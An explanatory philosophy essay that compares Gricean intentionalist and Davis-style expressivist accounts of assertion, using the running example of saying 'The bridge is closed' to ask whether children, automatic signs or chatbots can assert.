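# Intentionalist and expressivist accounts of assertion, and whether non-human systems can assert

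## What an account of assertion has to explain

Assertion is the act of claiming that something is the case. A driver who tells another driver, "The bridge is closed," asserts that the bridge is closed. Linguists, logicians and philosophers of language all use assertion to explain meaning, truth and inference, but they disagree about what the act consists in. Some theories explain assertion by the effect a speaker tries to have on a listener, and others by the belief the speaker's words express. The choice between these theories matters most for speakers other than adult humans.

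Suppose that the same sentence appears in three other places that morning. A three-year-old in the back seat, who has seen the barrier, says, "The bridge is closed." An automatic road sign a mile away displays those words when a sensor on the barrier trips. A chatbot, which is a product built on a language model (a neural network trained to predict text), gives them in reply to someone planning a route. The words have the same meaning and are true in each case, and a traveller could sensibly turn round because of any of them. The driver clearly made an assertion. It is harder to say whether the child and the chatbot did, and one might say that the highway authority, rather than the sign, made the assertion.

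The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* distinguishes between the surface and deep properties of assertion. Competent speakers recognise an assertion by its surface properties, such as the indicative mood. The deep properties are what asserting consists in. The outputs of the sign and the chatbot have all the surface properties, so the dispute over whether they assert must be about the deep ones.

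### Content and force

Modern accounts build on a distinction from the German logician Gottlob Frege. In *Some Frege Passages from Late Fragments on Logic*, he observes that a declarative sentence usually combines a thought with the assertion that the thought is true. A person can grasp the thought that the bridge is closed without taking a view on whether it is. To judge is to recognise inwardly that the thought is true, and to assert is to communicate that recognition. Philosophers now distinguish the *content* of an utterance from its *force*, which is how the speaker puts the content forward.

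"The bridge is closed," "Is the bridge closed?" and "Close the bridge!" have the same content but differ in force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* reports that Erik Stenius compared content to a chemical radical, a group of atoms that normally cannot exist by itself. Similarly, a speaker cannot make a move in a conversation with content alone, but has to assert it, ask whether it is true or command that it be made true.

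Content also occurs without force inside longer sentences. Someone who says, "If the bridge is closed, the ferry will be full," asserts the whole conditional but leaves open whether the bridge is closed. A person who accepts the conditional and then learns that the bridge is closed may conclude that the ferry will be full. That inference is valid only if "the bridge is closed" has the same meaning in both places, so when the clause is asserted, its force must come from something other than its meaning. This argument counts against Gilbert Ryle, who objected to the idea that the same thing can be asserted in one place and unasserted in another. Geach's *Assertion* reports that Ryle held that the clause after "if" is not a statement at all, and regretted that English uses the same words for the clause and the statement.

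Grammar is a good clue to assertoric force but does not guarantee it, and adding words to a sentence does not supply it. Frege noticed that "It is true that 2 is prime" means no more than "2 is prime". Donald Davidson later argued that no conventional sign could guarantee assertion, because actors and jokers would use the sign too. Nor does a speaker need a full declarative sentence to assert something. In one of Robert Stainton's examples, a person looks at a car, says "very fast" and so asserts that the car is very fast.

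### Austin's three acts

J. L. Austin, the Oxford philosopher who founded the general theory of speech acts, gave the subject most of its vocabulary. His *How To Do Things with Words* distinguishes three acts that a person may perform in a single utterance. The *locutionary* act is uttering words with a certain meaning. The *illocutionary* act is what the speaker does in saying them, such as asserting, asking or warning. The *perlocutionary* act is what the speaker brings about by saying them. The driver at the river utters an English sentence about a bridge, asserts that the bridge is closed, and gets the other driver to turn round.

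An utterance can have a perlocutionary effect even when the intended illocutionary act fails, as in Austin's example of trying to warn a man and only succeeding in alarming him. A rough test for distinguishing the two kinds of act is whether a speaker can perform the act by saying "I hereby" with the verb that names it. Someone can urge a person to leave by saying "I hereby urge you to leave", but cannot persuade anyone by saying "I hereby persuade you".

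Assertion is an illocutionary act, so an account of it has to explain what makes uttering a meaningful sentence a claim. Austin appealed to convention and to uptake, his term for the audience hearing the words and taking them in the right sense. Uptake is a more plausible requirement for warning than for asserting. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on assertion, Bill says that the station is closed without noticing that Lisa has left the room. He has failed to tell her so, but he has still asserted it. Against the appeal to convention, Harris, Fogal and Moss point out in *Speech Acts* that people can assert things and ask questions across international borders but cannot marry or testify across them, which suggests that asserting does not depend on local institutions as marrying does. If neither the listener's response nor a social procedure makes an utterance an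 assertion, the natural next candidate is the speaker's state of mind.

### Saying without asserting

When an actor in a play announces, "The bridge is closed," his character makes an assertion but he does not. A technician testing a microphone in a windowless room says, "It's raining," and it happens to be raining outside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on speech acts treats this as saying something true without making an assertion. Similarly, someone who mumbles in their sleep that they promise to climb the Eiffel Tower has not made a promise.

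A schoolchild reading aloud from a worksheet is a harder case. A child who reads out "The bridge is closed" may know that the bridge outside the classroom is closed, but is only practising reading and claims nothing. So uttering a sentence and believing it is not enough for assertion. The belief, or something else in the speaker, must also stand in the right relation to the utterance.

A report of what someone said can leave unclear which speech act they performed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Speech Acts* gives the example "She said that she would be more punctual in the future", which could describe a woman making a prediction, making a promise or rehearsing a part.

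### Four tests

An account of assertion should do at least the following:

1. separate asserting from guessing and from hinting;
2. count lies as assertions;
3. allow for assertions that have no audience, or a hostile one;
4. exclude recitation.

Guessing is hard to separate from asserting because both aim at truth. Someone who guesses or asserts that the bridge is closed is right if it is closed and wrong if it is open, and in both cases the speaker in some sense presents the content as true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* distinguishes the two by how much justification the speaker is expected to have. "How do you know?" is a fair challenge to an assertion, and a speaker who cannot meet it should take the claim back. A conjecture requires some reason but not a full justification, and a mere guess requires neither.

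Hinting differs in another way, since the speaker conveys one thing by saying something else. If a man asks where John is spending the summer and hears "Somewhere in Canada", he gathers that the speaker does not know exactly where, though the speaker has not asserted this. Similarly, when a traveller asks for the quickest road, a villager may reply, "I'd take the ferry," hinting that something is wrong with the bridge. If the bridge is fine, the villager has misled the traveller, but most people would hesitate to call the reply a lie.

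An account of assertion has to count lies as assertions. If a resident who wants less traffic on his street tells drivers that the bridge is closed, knowing that it is open, he has still claimed that it is closed, and the drivers will hold that claim against him. Austin distinguished speech acts that misfire, as when someone without the authority tries to name a ship, from those that succeed but are insincere, such as a promise the speaker does not mean to keep. Lies belong in the second group. It is also unwise to assume that deception always follows one plan, since in a double bluff the speaker deceives by telling the truth to a hearer he thinks will expect a lie.

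An account of assertion has to explain assertions made with no audience or to an audience that won't be persuaded. A suspect under questioning may repeat "I was at home" for the tenth time with no hope that anyone will believe it, and this is still an assertion. One could reply that assertion as a type has the characteristic aim of producing belief, even if some assertions lack that aim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on speech acts compares this to wings, which serve for flight although some winged birds cannot fly. The reply preserves the link between assertion and belief in others, but it creates a problem for anyone who wants to explain assertion by the speaker's own intention, since the suspect doesn't intend to produce belief.

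An account of assertion has to include lies but exclude lines recited by an actor. This is difficult because liars and actors both utter sentences they do not believe, so an account broad enough to include the liar may also include the actor. Max Black and Davidson suggested that a person who asserts something represents herself as believing it. This covers the liar, but an actor who says on stage that the bridge is closed also represents himself, in one sense, as believing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on assertion, the actor does not invite the audience to believe that he himself believes it. A theory that uses this distinction must explain what such an invitation is.

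### Two accounts and their place on the map

Intentionalism holds that an utterance is an assertion because the speaker intends it to have some effect on an addressee, typically producing a belief, and intends the addressee to recognise that intention. The view descends from Paul Grice's analysis of what it is for a speaker to mean something. Expressivism holds that an utterance is an assertion because it expresses the speaker's belief. Wayne Davis, Mitchell Green and Dorit Bar-On defend different versions of expressivism.

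Intentionalist and expressivist accounts are two of several kinds of theory of assertion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on assertion sorts theories by whether they make norms essential to asserting (normative) or do without them (descriptive), and by whether they focus on the speaker's relation to the content or to the hearer.

| | Directed at the content | Directed at the hearer |
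|---|---|---|
| **Descriptive** | To assert is to present a proposition as true | To assert is to express a belief, or to intend an effect on an addressee |
| **Normative** | A rule defines assertion, such as "assert only what you know" | To assert is to take on a responsibility, such as defending the claim |

Intentionalism and expressivism thus fall into the same category. Intentionalism clearly belongs there, but expressivism's place is debatable because some expressivists, Davis among them, want to leave the addressee out. This helps them account for the suspect and for people who talk to nobody, but the liar, who has no belief to express, seems to be a problem for them. Intentionalists can account for the liar, who plainly intends to produce a belief, but have trouble with the suspect, who does not. Leaving out the addressee also creates a problem that Harris and colleagues illustrate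 with a stock trader who holds a phone to each ear and shouts "sell!", telling one broker to sell his Apple shares and the other to sell his Google shares. He performs two acts with one utterance, and the obvious explanation is that he intends to affect two people differently.

Expressivism about assertion is a different theory from expressivism in ethics. As Schroeder describes it in *Expression for Expressivists* (2008), the ethical view holds that to make a moral judgement is to express an attitude other than belief, so that "murder is wrong" expresses something like disapproval. The ethical view concerns which state of mind moral language expresses, while expressivism about assertion concerns what makes any utterance an assertion, whatever its subject. A philosopher can accept either view and reject the other. Harris and colleagues call the view about speech acts "expressionism" to prevent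 confusion. Both views have a weak point in their reliance on the word "express". Allan Gibbard, a leading expressivist in ethics, thought almost everyone would accept that words express judgements, and Schroeder replies that this depends heavily on what "express" means. Much of the disagreement between Davis, Green and Bar-On about assertion is also over the meaning of that word.

### Having a belief and having the concept of belief

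Someone who believes that the bridge is closed takes it to be closed, and steers, plans and feels surprise accordingly. Having the *concept* of belief means being able to think of someone, including oneself, as believing something. A dog that runs to the cupboard may well believe that there is food inside without ever having thought about beliefs. Similarly, wanting to reach the far bank and trying to get there differs from thinking of a person as trying to get there.

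The driver who intends the other driver to believe that the bridge is closed has an intention about a belief, and it is hard to see how he could have that intention without the concept of belief. Harris and colleagues accordingly say that intentionalism requires speakers to have an advanced capacity to represent other agents' mental states. They add that three-year-olds talk but routinely fail explicit tests of whether they understand that others can hold false beliefs, although newer methods suggest that even infants have some grasp of this.

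Expressivism may require less of speakers than intentionalism does, depending on how it explains expressing a belief. Kent Bach and Robert Harnish, who are intentionalists, say that a speaker expresses a belief by intending the hearer to take the utterance as a reason to think the speaker has it. This account covers lies as well as sincere claims, but it requires the speaker to have all the concepts this intention involves, such as belief and reason. Bernard Williams held that sincere assertions are simply direct expressions of belief, and that only insincere ones require an intention about what the hearer will think. On his view, a child could make sincere assertions before being able to lie.

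### Three ways to fall short

A system that produces sentences may have no mental states at all. A sensor-triggered road sign is a clear example. It has no belief for its words to express, and the only intentions involved are those of the people who designed and installed it. On both accounts, such a system cannot assert anything in its own right.

A creature may instead have beliefs and aims but no concepts of them. The three-year-old knows that the bridge is closed but may not yet be able to think about what her father believes. If she can't, then on a strict intentionalist account she asserts nothing, while an expressivist who follows Williams can accept her remark as an assertion.

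A speaker can also have beliefs, and the concepts to think about them, without any intention about an audience. A man alone in his car who mutters "The bridge is closed" is briefly in this state. A machine might always be in it, if it had beliefs and could represent what people think but produced its sentences without aiming to change anyone's mind. Expressivism, unlike intentionalism, leaves room for such a machine to assert things. We can't tell from the printed words "The bridge is closed" which of these descriptions, if any, fits the chatbot, because that depends on what goes on inside it.

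## Assertion as an intended effect on an addressee

Speakers mean, roughly, what they are trying to get across. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication*, Anne says "I know where the keys are" and intends her audience to believe that she does. Paul Grice developed this idea into an analysis of *speaker meaning*, which is what a person means by an utterance on an occasion, as opposed to what the words mean in the language. P. F. Strawson then used the analysis to explain Austin's illocutionary acts. Millikan (2021), in *Proper Function and Convention in Speech Acts*, credits Strawson with that step, although she rejects the whole Gricean theory of communication.

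### What intentions explain

Austin held that every illocutionary act conforms to a convention. In *Intention and Convention in Speech Acts*, Strawson (1964) accepted this only for acts that belong to an established procedure. When the foreman of a jury says "guilty" at the proper moment, legal convention makes his word a verdict. But someone who calls to a skater, "The ice over there is very thin," gives a warning without following any convention except those that fix what the words mean. Similarly, a person can say "Don't go" as an entreaty without kneeling and raising her arms. Strawson thought that insisting on a convention in every case would be like supposing that all love affairs follow the *Roman de la Rose*, a medieval poem about courtship.

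Intentionalists distinguish these acts by the response the speaker aims to produce. A speaker aims to produce belief when asserting and action when requesting. According to Harris and colleagues, most intentionalists treat questions as requests for an answer. A driver who warns another that the bridge is closed wants her to believe that it is closed and to be on her guard, and wants her to recognise both aims. One idea thus covers many kinds of speech act. Theories that define assertion by a rule such as "assert only what you know" don't yet cover as many, since nobody has tried to supply matching rules for asking and requesting.

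Intentionalism also neatly explains how an assertion can succeed or fail. The driver asserts that the bridge is closed just by speaking with the right intention. He communicates if the other driver recognises what he wants her to believe, and he convinces her if she believes it. If she takes him for a practical joker and drives on, she has still understood him. Strawson used this to explain Austin's notion of uptake, arguing that a hearer understands an utterance correctly only if she recognises the speaker's intention.

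The same account explains why "I hereby urge you to leave" works and "I hereby persuade you to leave" does not. Strawson observed that people can speak with authority about what they intend, but not about how things will turn out. A speaker also has a motive to make the intention plain, because the attempt to communicate fails unless the hearer grasps it. Saying "I hereby urge you" makes it plain, but no form of words can guarantee that the hearer is persuaded. Nobody says "I hereby insinuate" either, because a person who insinuates something wants the hearer only to suspect the intention.

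Schiller adds in *Directing Thought* that if we keep a speaker's intention fixed and vary everything else about the context, the communicative significance of the act stays the same. Some philosophers would deny this because they think the audience's response helps determine which act the speaker performed.

An old objection to intentionalism is that it would let people assert anything with any words, like Humpty Dumpty in Lewis Carroll's story. Intentionalists reply that rational people can intend only what they think possible, and nobody can rationally intend to convey the whole of the Pentagon Papers with a wink. The conventions of a language therefore limit what speakers can assert by limiting what they can hope to communicate. On this view, if someone says "it's warm in here" because he wrongly believes that this is the local way of saying that it is cold, he asserts that it is cold.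 Harris and colleagues admit that this is counterintuitive, but a hearer would have to interpret him that way to understand him.

### Grice's three clauses

*Meaning* (Grice 1957) distinguishes two senses of "mean". Spots mean measles only if the patient has measles, but three rings on a bus's bell mean that the bus is full even if the conductor is mistaken. Grice called the first kind natural meaning and the second nonnatural. The meaning of an assertion is nonnatural, since people can assert what is false.

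Grice explained nonnatural meaning by what the person producing a sign intends. He rejected C. L. Stevenson's causal account, on which a sign means something because a certain belief tends to produce the sign and the sign tends to produce that belief. Grice objected that people tend to put on a tailcoat when they think they are going to a dance, and onlookers tend to draw the right conclusion, but putting on a tailcoat doesn't tell anyone anything.

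Grice first proposed that a speaker means that *p* by intending to make an audience believe that *p*. But suppose Grice leaves another man's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so the detective will think that man did it. Grice intends to produce a belief, yet he has not said that the man is guilty by leaving the handkerchief there. His plan works only if the detective never learns of it.

So the speaker must also intend the audience to recognise the intention. This condition is still too weak, as Grice showed with Herod, who presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist on a charger. Herod intends her to believe that John is dead, and he doesn't mind her knowing that he intends it. But he has not *told* her that John is dead, because the head is proof of it whatever she thinks about his intentions. Similarly, a child who feels faint may let its mother see how pale it is without telling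 her that it is ill.

To find what is missing, Grice compared showing a man a photograph of his wife with another man and showing him a drawing of the same scene. The photograph would make the husband suspicious even if he found it by accident. The drawing gives him a reason for suspicion only if he thinks the person who drew it was trying to inform him of something, rather than doodling. Grice concluded that the audience's recognition of the intention must help produce the belief.

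Grice was analysing meaning in general, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on assertion points out that his conditions convert easily into a definition of asserting. A driver asserts to another driver that the bridge is closed if, in saying so,

1. he intends her to believe that the bridge is closed;
2. he intends her to recognise that he intends this;
3. he intends her recognition of it to be at least part of her reason for believing that the bridge is closed.

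The word "reason" in the third clause excludes mere causes. Grice imagined a man who blushes whenever he recognises that a special grunt is intended to make him blush. The man blushes because he recognises the intention, but Grice did not think the grunt meant anything, because the man has no control over whether he blushes. A hearer, however, can refuse to believe what a speaker tells her. Her recognition of the driver's intention is a reason for belief only if she assumes, for instance, that he wouldn't want her to think the bridge was closed unless it was.

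Only the speaker's primary intention contributes to the meaning. The driver may hope that the other driver will turn round, but if he expects her to do so just because she believes the bridge is closed, this hope is not part of what he asserts. Grice was also inclined to say that a red traffic light means that the traffic is to stop, although it would be odd to say that the town corporation meant this by the change of light. He thought the light's meaning still involved some reference to somebody's intentions, and an intentionalist can say the same of the automatic road sign.

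### Strawson's counterexample and the regress

Strawson found a case that satisfies all three of Grice's clauses although nobody tells anybody anything. In a version adapted to the bridge, a man drags a fake barrier across the road. He knows that a woman is watching him from the trees, and that she thinks he hasn't seen her. She won't take the barrier as genuine evidence, since she saw him put it there. But she will realise that he wants her to think the bridge is closed and, because she trusts him not to want this unless it is true, she will believe it. He intends all of this. Yet she believes that she has found this out by spying, not that he is telling her.

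The man does not intend the woman to see that he is making his intention known to her. Strawson therefore added a fourth clause, that the speaker intends the hearer to recognise the intention in the second clause. He did not claim that four clauses were enough, and they are not. Suppose the man glances towards the trees, as if by accident, so that the woman learns he knows she is there. She can now work out that he wants her to recognise what he is trying to make her believe, which satisfies the fourth clause. But he has staged the glance and hopes she won't realise it. A fifth clause would exclude this trick, but a cleverer one could satisfy all five. Strawson thought an endless series of intentions need not be objectionable in itself, but he called the openness of communication "logically embarrassing" for anyone who wants a finished list of conditions.

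Stephen Schiffer's *Meaning* (1972) offers a solution that Strawson had hinted at when he spoke of a situation being clear to both parties, and of that fact being clear to both as well. Schiffer describes two people sitting at a table with a candle between them. Each knows that the candle is there, knows that the other knows it, knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. Schiffer calls this *mutual knowledge*. On his account, the speaker intends to make it mutual knowledge that he spoke in order to produce a certain response. The man with the barrier has no such intention, since his trick depends on the woman not knowing that he knows she is there. The endless series is supposed to be harmless because the people at the table don't think an infinite number of thoughts. They can see the candle and each other, so they can work out any step in the series if they need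 to. Schiffer's solution therefore depends on counting as knowledge many things that a person has never thought about.

John Searle, in *Speech Acts* (1969), and later Bach and Harnish relied instead on a *reflexive* communicative intention, an intention to affect a hearer partly through her recognising that very intention. On this account, the driver has a single intention, which refers to itself, and no separate higher-order intention to hide. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson objected that the content of such an intention would be infinitely long if spelled out, and so too long for a human mind to grasp. A defender can answer that nobody has to spell it out, since even a short sentence such as "This sentence is in English" can refer to itself.

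Grice proposed a third remedy in *Utterer's Meaning and Intentions* (1969), which was to ban deceptive intentions instead of adding more intentions. The speaker must not intend the hearer to rely on a step in her reasoning while also intending her to think that he does not intend her to rely on it. The man in the road breaks this rule whether his deception is at the first level or the fifth. An honest speaker can obey the rule without thinking about it, so it is much less demanding than an extra clause.

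### Hearers who already know

Grice's first clause faced a different problem: speakers seem to assert things without trying to make the addressee believe them. A pupil who says in an oral examination that the Battle of Waterloo took place in 1815 seems to be making an assertion, but he isn't trying to make the examiner believe it, since he assumes that the examiner knows the date. The same is true of a child who admits to breaking a window after his mother has seen him do it, or a friend who supplies a name that someone has momentarily forgotten.

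Reminders are fairly simple to handle. Someone who has momentarily forgotten a name still knows it in a sense, and the speaker wants to bring it back to mind. In his 1969 paper, Grice considers making an *activated* belief the intended effect. But this doesn't help with the examinee, because the examiner already has the date in mind. Grice therefore proposed that a person who says that *p* intends the hearer to think that the *speaker* believes that *p*. The examinee does intend this, since he wants the examiner to see that he knows the date. In many ordinary cases the speaker also intends the hearer to come to believe that *p* as a result, but the account no longer requires this.

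The change also helps with a case in which a man is talking to a woman who distrusts his judgement so much that she believes the opposite of whatever he seems to think. He tells her that his mother thinks highly of her, intending her to conclude that his mother has a low opinion of her. Grice felt some inclination to say that the man still means that his mother thinks highly of her. The 1957 analysis rules this out because he doesn't intend her to believe it, but the 1969 analysis allows it because he intends her to think that he believes it.

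Bach and Harnish weakened the intended effect further in *Linguistic Communication and Speech Acts* (1979). Their definition of asserting looks expressivist. A speaker asserts that *p* by expressing two attitudes, a belief that *p* and an intention that the hearer believe that *p*. But by expressing an attitude they mean reflexively intending the hearer to take the utterance as a reason to think that one has it. So the driver, in asserting that the bridge is closed, reflexively intends the other driver to take his utterance

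- as a reason to think that he believes that the bridge is closed, and
- as a reason to think that he intends her to believe that it is closed.

On this account, the driver can express a belief that he does not have. He must have a hearer in mind, however, so muttering a belief to himself does not express it, no matter how strongly he holds it or how directly it causes him to speak. Bach and Harnish are therefore intentionalists about expression itself. They also require less of the hearer than Grice did, because a reason to think something can be weak enough for other evidence to outweigh it.

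### Hostile and absent audiences

Joan of Arc tells her accusers, "God tells me what to do," although she knows that they are too prejudiced to believe her. In *Assertion and Convention*, Green uses this example, taken from Frank Vlach, to argue that speakers need not intend to affect their addressees at all. The example clearly refutes the 1957 analysis. If rational people can intend only what they think possible, as intentionalists say in reply to the Humpty Dumpty objection, then Joan cannot intend to convince her accusers.

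Joan may still intend her judges to think that she believes what she says, which is all that the 1969 analysis requires. But if she expects them to regard her as a fraud, she can't intend this either. Bach and Harnish can say that she at least offers them a reason to think her sincere, which they ought to accept even if they won't. That is plausible for Joan, but less so for the suspect who repeats "I was at home" for the tenth time, because he may no longer care what the police have reason to think.

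An intentionalist could weaken the account to require only that speakers intend their hearers to understand them. Searle held this view, and objected that Grice had confused illocutionary acts with their perlocutionary effects. Joan surely intends her accusers to understand her, but they have to understand her as doing something in particular. If that something is asserting, the definition is circular. Searle avoided the circularity by appealing to rules of language under which her utterance counts as an undertaking that things are as she says. This brings back rules of force, which Strawson had hoped to do without for ordinary speech acts.

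Someone who speaks to nobody is a harder case. Green imagines speaking unkind words to a portrait of his rich uncle, who has recently died and left him only that portrait. He knows a portrait can't form beliefs. In the 1969 paper, Grice dealt with missing audiences by distinguishing three situations.

Grice's revised analysis replaces the particular hearer with anyone who has some property, such as being a passer-by, knowing English or being the writer. This lets it cover three kinds of case. In the first, the speaker thinks that there could be an audience at some time, as when someone puts up a notice for possible trespassers or keeps a diary that she may later read herself. In the second, the speaker imagines an audience, as when rehearsing a conversation. In the third, there is no audience, real or imagined, but the speaker still intends to use words that a certain kind of person *would*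 respond to in a certain way.

On this analysis, the nephew's remarks to the portrait could be assertions, because he imagines his uncle hearing them. An intentionalist could also deny this, on the grounds that he is only pretending to tell his uncle what he thinks of him. The analysis also fits diaries that are written for the diarist's future self. But a woman who writes "The bridge is closed" in a notebook and burns the page at once has no future reader in mind, and may not care how anyone would respond. Perhaps she still intends her words to be intelligible to people who know English, but almost everyone who uses a language intends that, including an actor learning his lines. The easier the condition is for solitary speakers to satisfy, the less it explains what makes their words assertions.

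### Asserting what one has also proved

Green cites another example from Vlach, against Grice's third clause. A mathematics teacher proves Desargues's theorem and then states it to her class. She wants the pupils to believe it because of the proof, and she would be disappointed if any of them believed it even partly because she intended them to. Yet she has surely asserted the theorem. Similarly, if both drivers at the river can see the barrier, the first can still assert that the bridge is closed without intending the second to rely on his word.

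Grice meant the case of Herod to justify the third clause. The teacher's proof, like the head on the charger, is convincing whether or not the audience relies on the person presenting it. Unlike Herod, however, the teacher says something. This may show that relying on the speaker is typical of telling people things but not essential to asserting them.

The later analyses handle this case better because both allow the proof to be the pupils' reason for believing the theorem. Under Grice's 1969 change, the pupils' recognition of the teacher's intention has to contribute only to their thinking that she believes the theorem. On Bach and Harnish's definition, they only have to take her utterance as a reason to think that she believes it and wants them to believe it. But it would be odd if a teacher who had just proved a theorem cared mainly about what her pupils think she believes. Green concludes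 that Grice was right to require openness and wrong to require an intended effect on others.

### Assertion and the common ground

Some recent intentionalists still hold that a speaker who asserts something intends an effect on others, but they no longer identify that effect with belief. They build on Robert Stalnaker's idea of the *common ground* of a conversation, the information that the participants treat as true for the purposes of that conversation. A proposition is in the common ground between two people when both accept it, both accept that they both accept it, and so on. This pattern resembles Schiffer's mutual knowledge, with acceptance in place of knowledge.

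A person can accept a claim in this sense without believing it. Schiller discusses an example from Stalnaker in which Alice tells Bob that "the man drinking a martini" is a philosopher. Bob knows that the man's glass contains Perrier, but correcting her would be pointless, so he accepts for the time being that the man is drinking a martini. Schiller adds the case of someone who complains that his colleagues don't respect him. A friend who thinks he is exaggerating may still ask, out of pity, what they have done. In Schiller's view the assertion has succeeded, because the conversation now proceeds as if the complaint were true.

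Under the definition Schiller draws from this, a driver asserts that the bridge is closed if he reflexively intends the other driver to accept, for the purposes of their conversation, that it is closed, and to accept this partly for a reason that the context makes salient. Schiller argues that every assertion is a kind of directive because accepting something is a matter of how one acts, so that to assert something is in effect to instruct someone to act as though it were true.

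This version can account for assertions to people who politely disbelieve them, but it has trouble with openly hostile audiences such as Joan's judges, who she knows won't accept her claim even for the sake of argument. Reminders are also a problem if the information was already in the common ground, since Stalnaker held that asserting what the participants already presuppose is an attempt to do what is already done. The definition also fails to distinguish assertion from conjecture, which can change the common ground in the same way. Stalnaker denied that the rule for changing the context defines assertion, and said that a full account would also have to mention norms and commitments. Schiller agrees that something more may distinguish assertion, but maintains that assertion will still be a special kind of directive.

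### How many attitudes the driver must keep track of

Piwek (2024), in *Are conversational large language models speakers?*, remarks that Grice's definition assumes a prior understanding of belief, intention and recognition. Piwek means that a theorist needs this understanding to use the definition. But the intentions that Grice attributes to ordinary speakers contain the same notions, so speakers seem to need that understanding too.

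We can measure the demand by counting nested attitudes, starting with the driver's intention. "He *intends* her to *believe* that the bridge is closed" has two. Grice's second clause has four: he *intends* her to *recognise* that he *intends* her to *believe* it. Strawson's fourth clause has six: he *intends* her to *recognise* that he *intends* her to *recognise* that he *intends* her to *believe* it. Each further step in the regress adds two.

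Few drivers would think that the last sentence describes them. Grice said that he did not want to fill our talking life with "armies of complicated psychological occurrences". He thought that speakers rarely formulate their intentions explicitly, and that we normally judge what they intend from the context and from what people usually convey with the same words. For example, we assume that a man who calls for a "pump" at a fire does not want a bicycle pump. Teaching material from the Open University suggests that Grice could compare such intentions to a typist's skill, which is deliberate at first and gradually becomes unconscious, but adds that many readers remain unconvinced. Even if the comparison is right, speakers may still need these concepts, although they need not be aware of applying them.

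The table gives the most deeply nested intention on each version, together with the concepts that the driver needs in order to have it.

| Version | Attitudes, from the outside in | Number | Concepts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing a belief, as with the handkerchief | intends, believes | 2 | belief |
| Grice, 1957 | intends, recognises, intends, believes | 4 | belief, intention, recognition, reason |
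| Strawson, 1964 | intends, recognises, intends, recognises, intends, believes | 6 | the same |
| Schiffer, 1972 | intends, then knowledge of knowledge without end | no limit | the same, and knowledge |
| Grice, 1969 | intends, recognises, intends, thinks, believes | 5 | the same as in 1957 |
| Bach and Harnish, 1979 | intends, takes as a reason, thinks, intends, believes | 5, or 7 if the self-reference is unfolded once | belief, intention, recognition, reason |
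| Common ground, in Schiller's definition | intends, accepts | 2, or 4 if the self-reference is unfolded once | acceptance, intention, recognition, reason |

Replacing belief with acceptance is the only one of these changes that might mean the driver doesn't need the concept of belief, since he may be able to think of the other driver as going along with something without thinking of her as believing it. He would still need the concept of intention. The philosopher Armstrong suggested replacing the speaker's intentions with objectives, but on any of these intentionalist accounts, a speaker who cannot think about other people's states of mind cannot assert that the bridge is closed.

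## Davis: assertion as giving an indication of one's belief

All the intentionalist definitions require a speaker to think about the mind of the person she is addressing. Wayne Davis thinks this requirement is a mistake. In *Meaning, Expression, and Thought*, Davis (2002) accepts Grice's programme, which explains what words mean by what speakers mean, and what speakers mean by what they intend, but he thinks a different intention is central. On his account, the driver who says that the bridge is closed intends his words to be an indication that he believes it. He probably also wants the other driver to believe it, but his assertion does not depend on that.

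Davis thinks Grice was misled by the assumption that to mean something is to try to communicate. We communicate *with* someone and tell things *to* someone, but we don't say that a speaker meant *to* someone that the bridge was closed. Like Strawson, Davis thinks that understanding a speaker requires recognising his intentions, so a Gricean analysis suits communication better than meaning. Suppose a man sends Alan an unsigned note saying that Alan's wife is having an affair, knowing that Alan wouldn't believe it if he knew who had written it. The writer may not care whether Alan realises that someone is trying to convince him, since just considering the possibility will make Alan notice the evidence, but the writer still means what he wrote.

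In a later reply to Green, *Expressing, meaning, showing, and intending to indicate* (Davis 2008), Davis denies that reflexive intentions play any part in meaning or expression. He still thinks some speech acts need an addressee. Nobody can ask a person to do something, he says, without communicating with her. So he can agree that the stock trader with two telephones gives two different instructions, and still deny that an assertion needs an addressee.

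### The definition, clause by clause

Davis defines what it is to express any mental state Ψ that the speaker can identify by introspection. A speaker expresses Ψ if and only if he "performs an observable act as an indication of occurrent Ψ" and does so "without thereby covertly simulating an unintentional indication of Ψ". Buchanan (2012), in *Meaning, Expression, and Evidence*, argues that the analysis fails but calls it refreshingly simple, and it is simpler than an analysis that requires a series of nested intentions.

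The act must be observable, although nobody has to observe it. A driver expresses a belief by saying "The bridge is closed" aloud in the ordinary way, but he expresses nothing if he says it only in his head.

An *indication* is a piece of evidence. Davis says roughly that A indicates B if a causal or statistical connection between them would give a suitably placed observer a reason to expect B. The evidence can be weak. A symptom may indicate a disease even if most people with the symptom don't have the disease.

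The word "as" adds the requirement of an intention. People who buy car insurance give evidence that they think driving is risky, but they normally buy it for the cover and don't express that belief. Davis also imagines a spy who puts on a bulletproof vest, knowing that another spy is watching. If he only wants protection, he doesn't express the belief that he may be shot, even though he realises that the vest reveals it. He does express it if he wants to display the belief, whether or not he also wants protection.

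The speaker must intend the act itself to be the indication of belief. A man who asks for chalk so that he can write *e = mc²* on a blackboard expresses his belief in the equation when he writes it, not when he asks for the chalk. But the act doesn't have to succeed in indicating anything. Suppose an experimenter falsely tells a man that pressing a red button indicates that he believes a passing object is red. When someone asks him the colour of an object, he presses the button. In Davis's view he has expressed the belief that it is red, because he meant pressing the button to indicate that belief.

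John McDowell and Stephen Neale object to accounts of this kind, arguing that speakers mainly want to give information about the world, not about themselves. The driver, for example, wants to talk about the bridge. Davis replies that the intention to indicate a belief need not be the speaker's main one. Someone who wants to light a room also intends to flip the switch. Similarly, the driver can intend his words to indicate his belief as a means of informing the other driver about the bridge.

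The clause about simulation excludes cases where someone deceptively passes off a deliberate sign of belief as an unintended one. Suppose someone asks a passenger coming off the ferry what the crossing was like, and he answers with a deliberate, obvious frown. He has expressed the belief that it was bad. Now suppose he fakes a wince instead, hoping the other person will think he couldn't help it. He still wants to indicate that belief, but he expresses nothing because he is passing the wince off as unintended. Davis's example is Stu, who spits out a friend's cooking. Stu means that the food is awful if he is openly imitating disgust, but he doesn't mean anything by it if he wants his friend to mistake the performance for a reflex.

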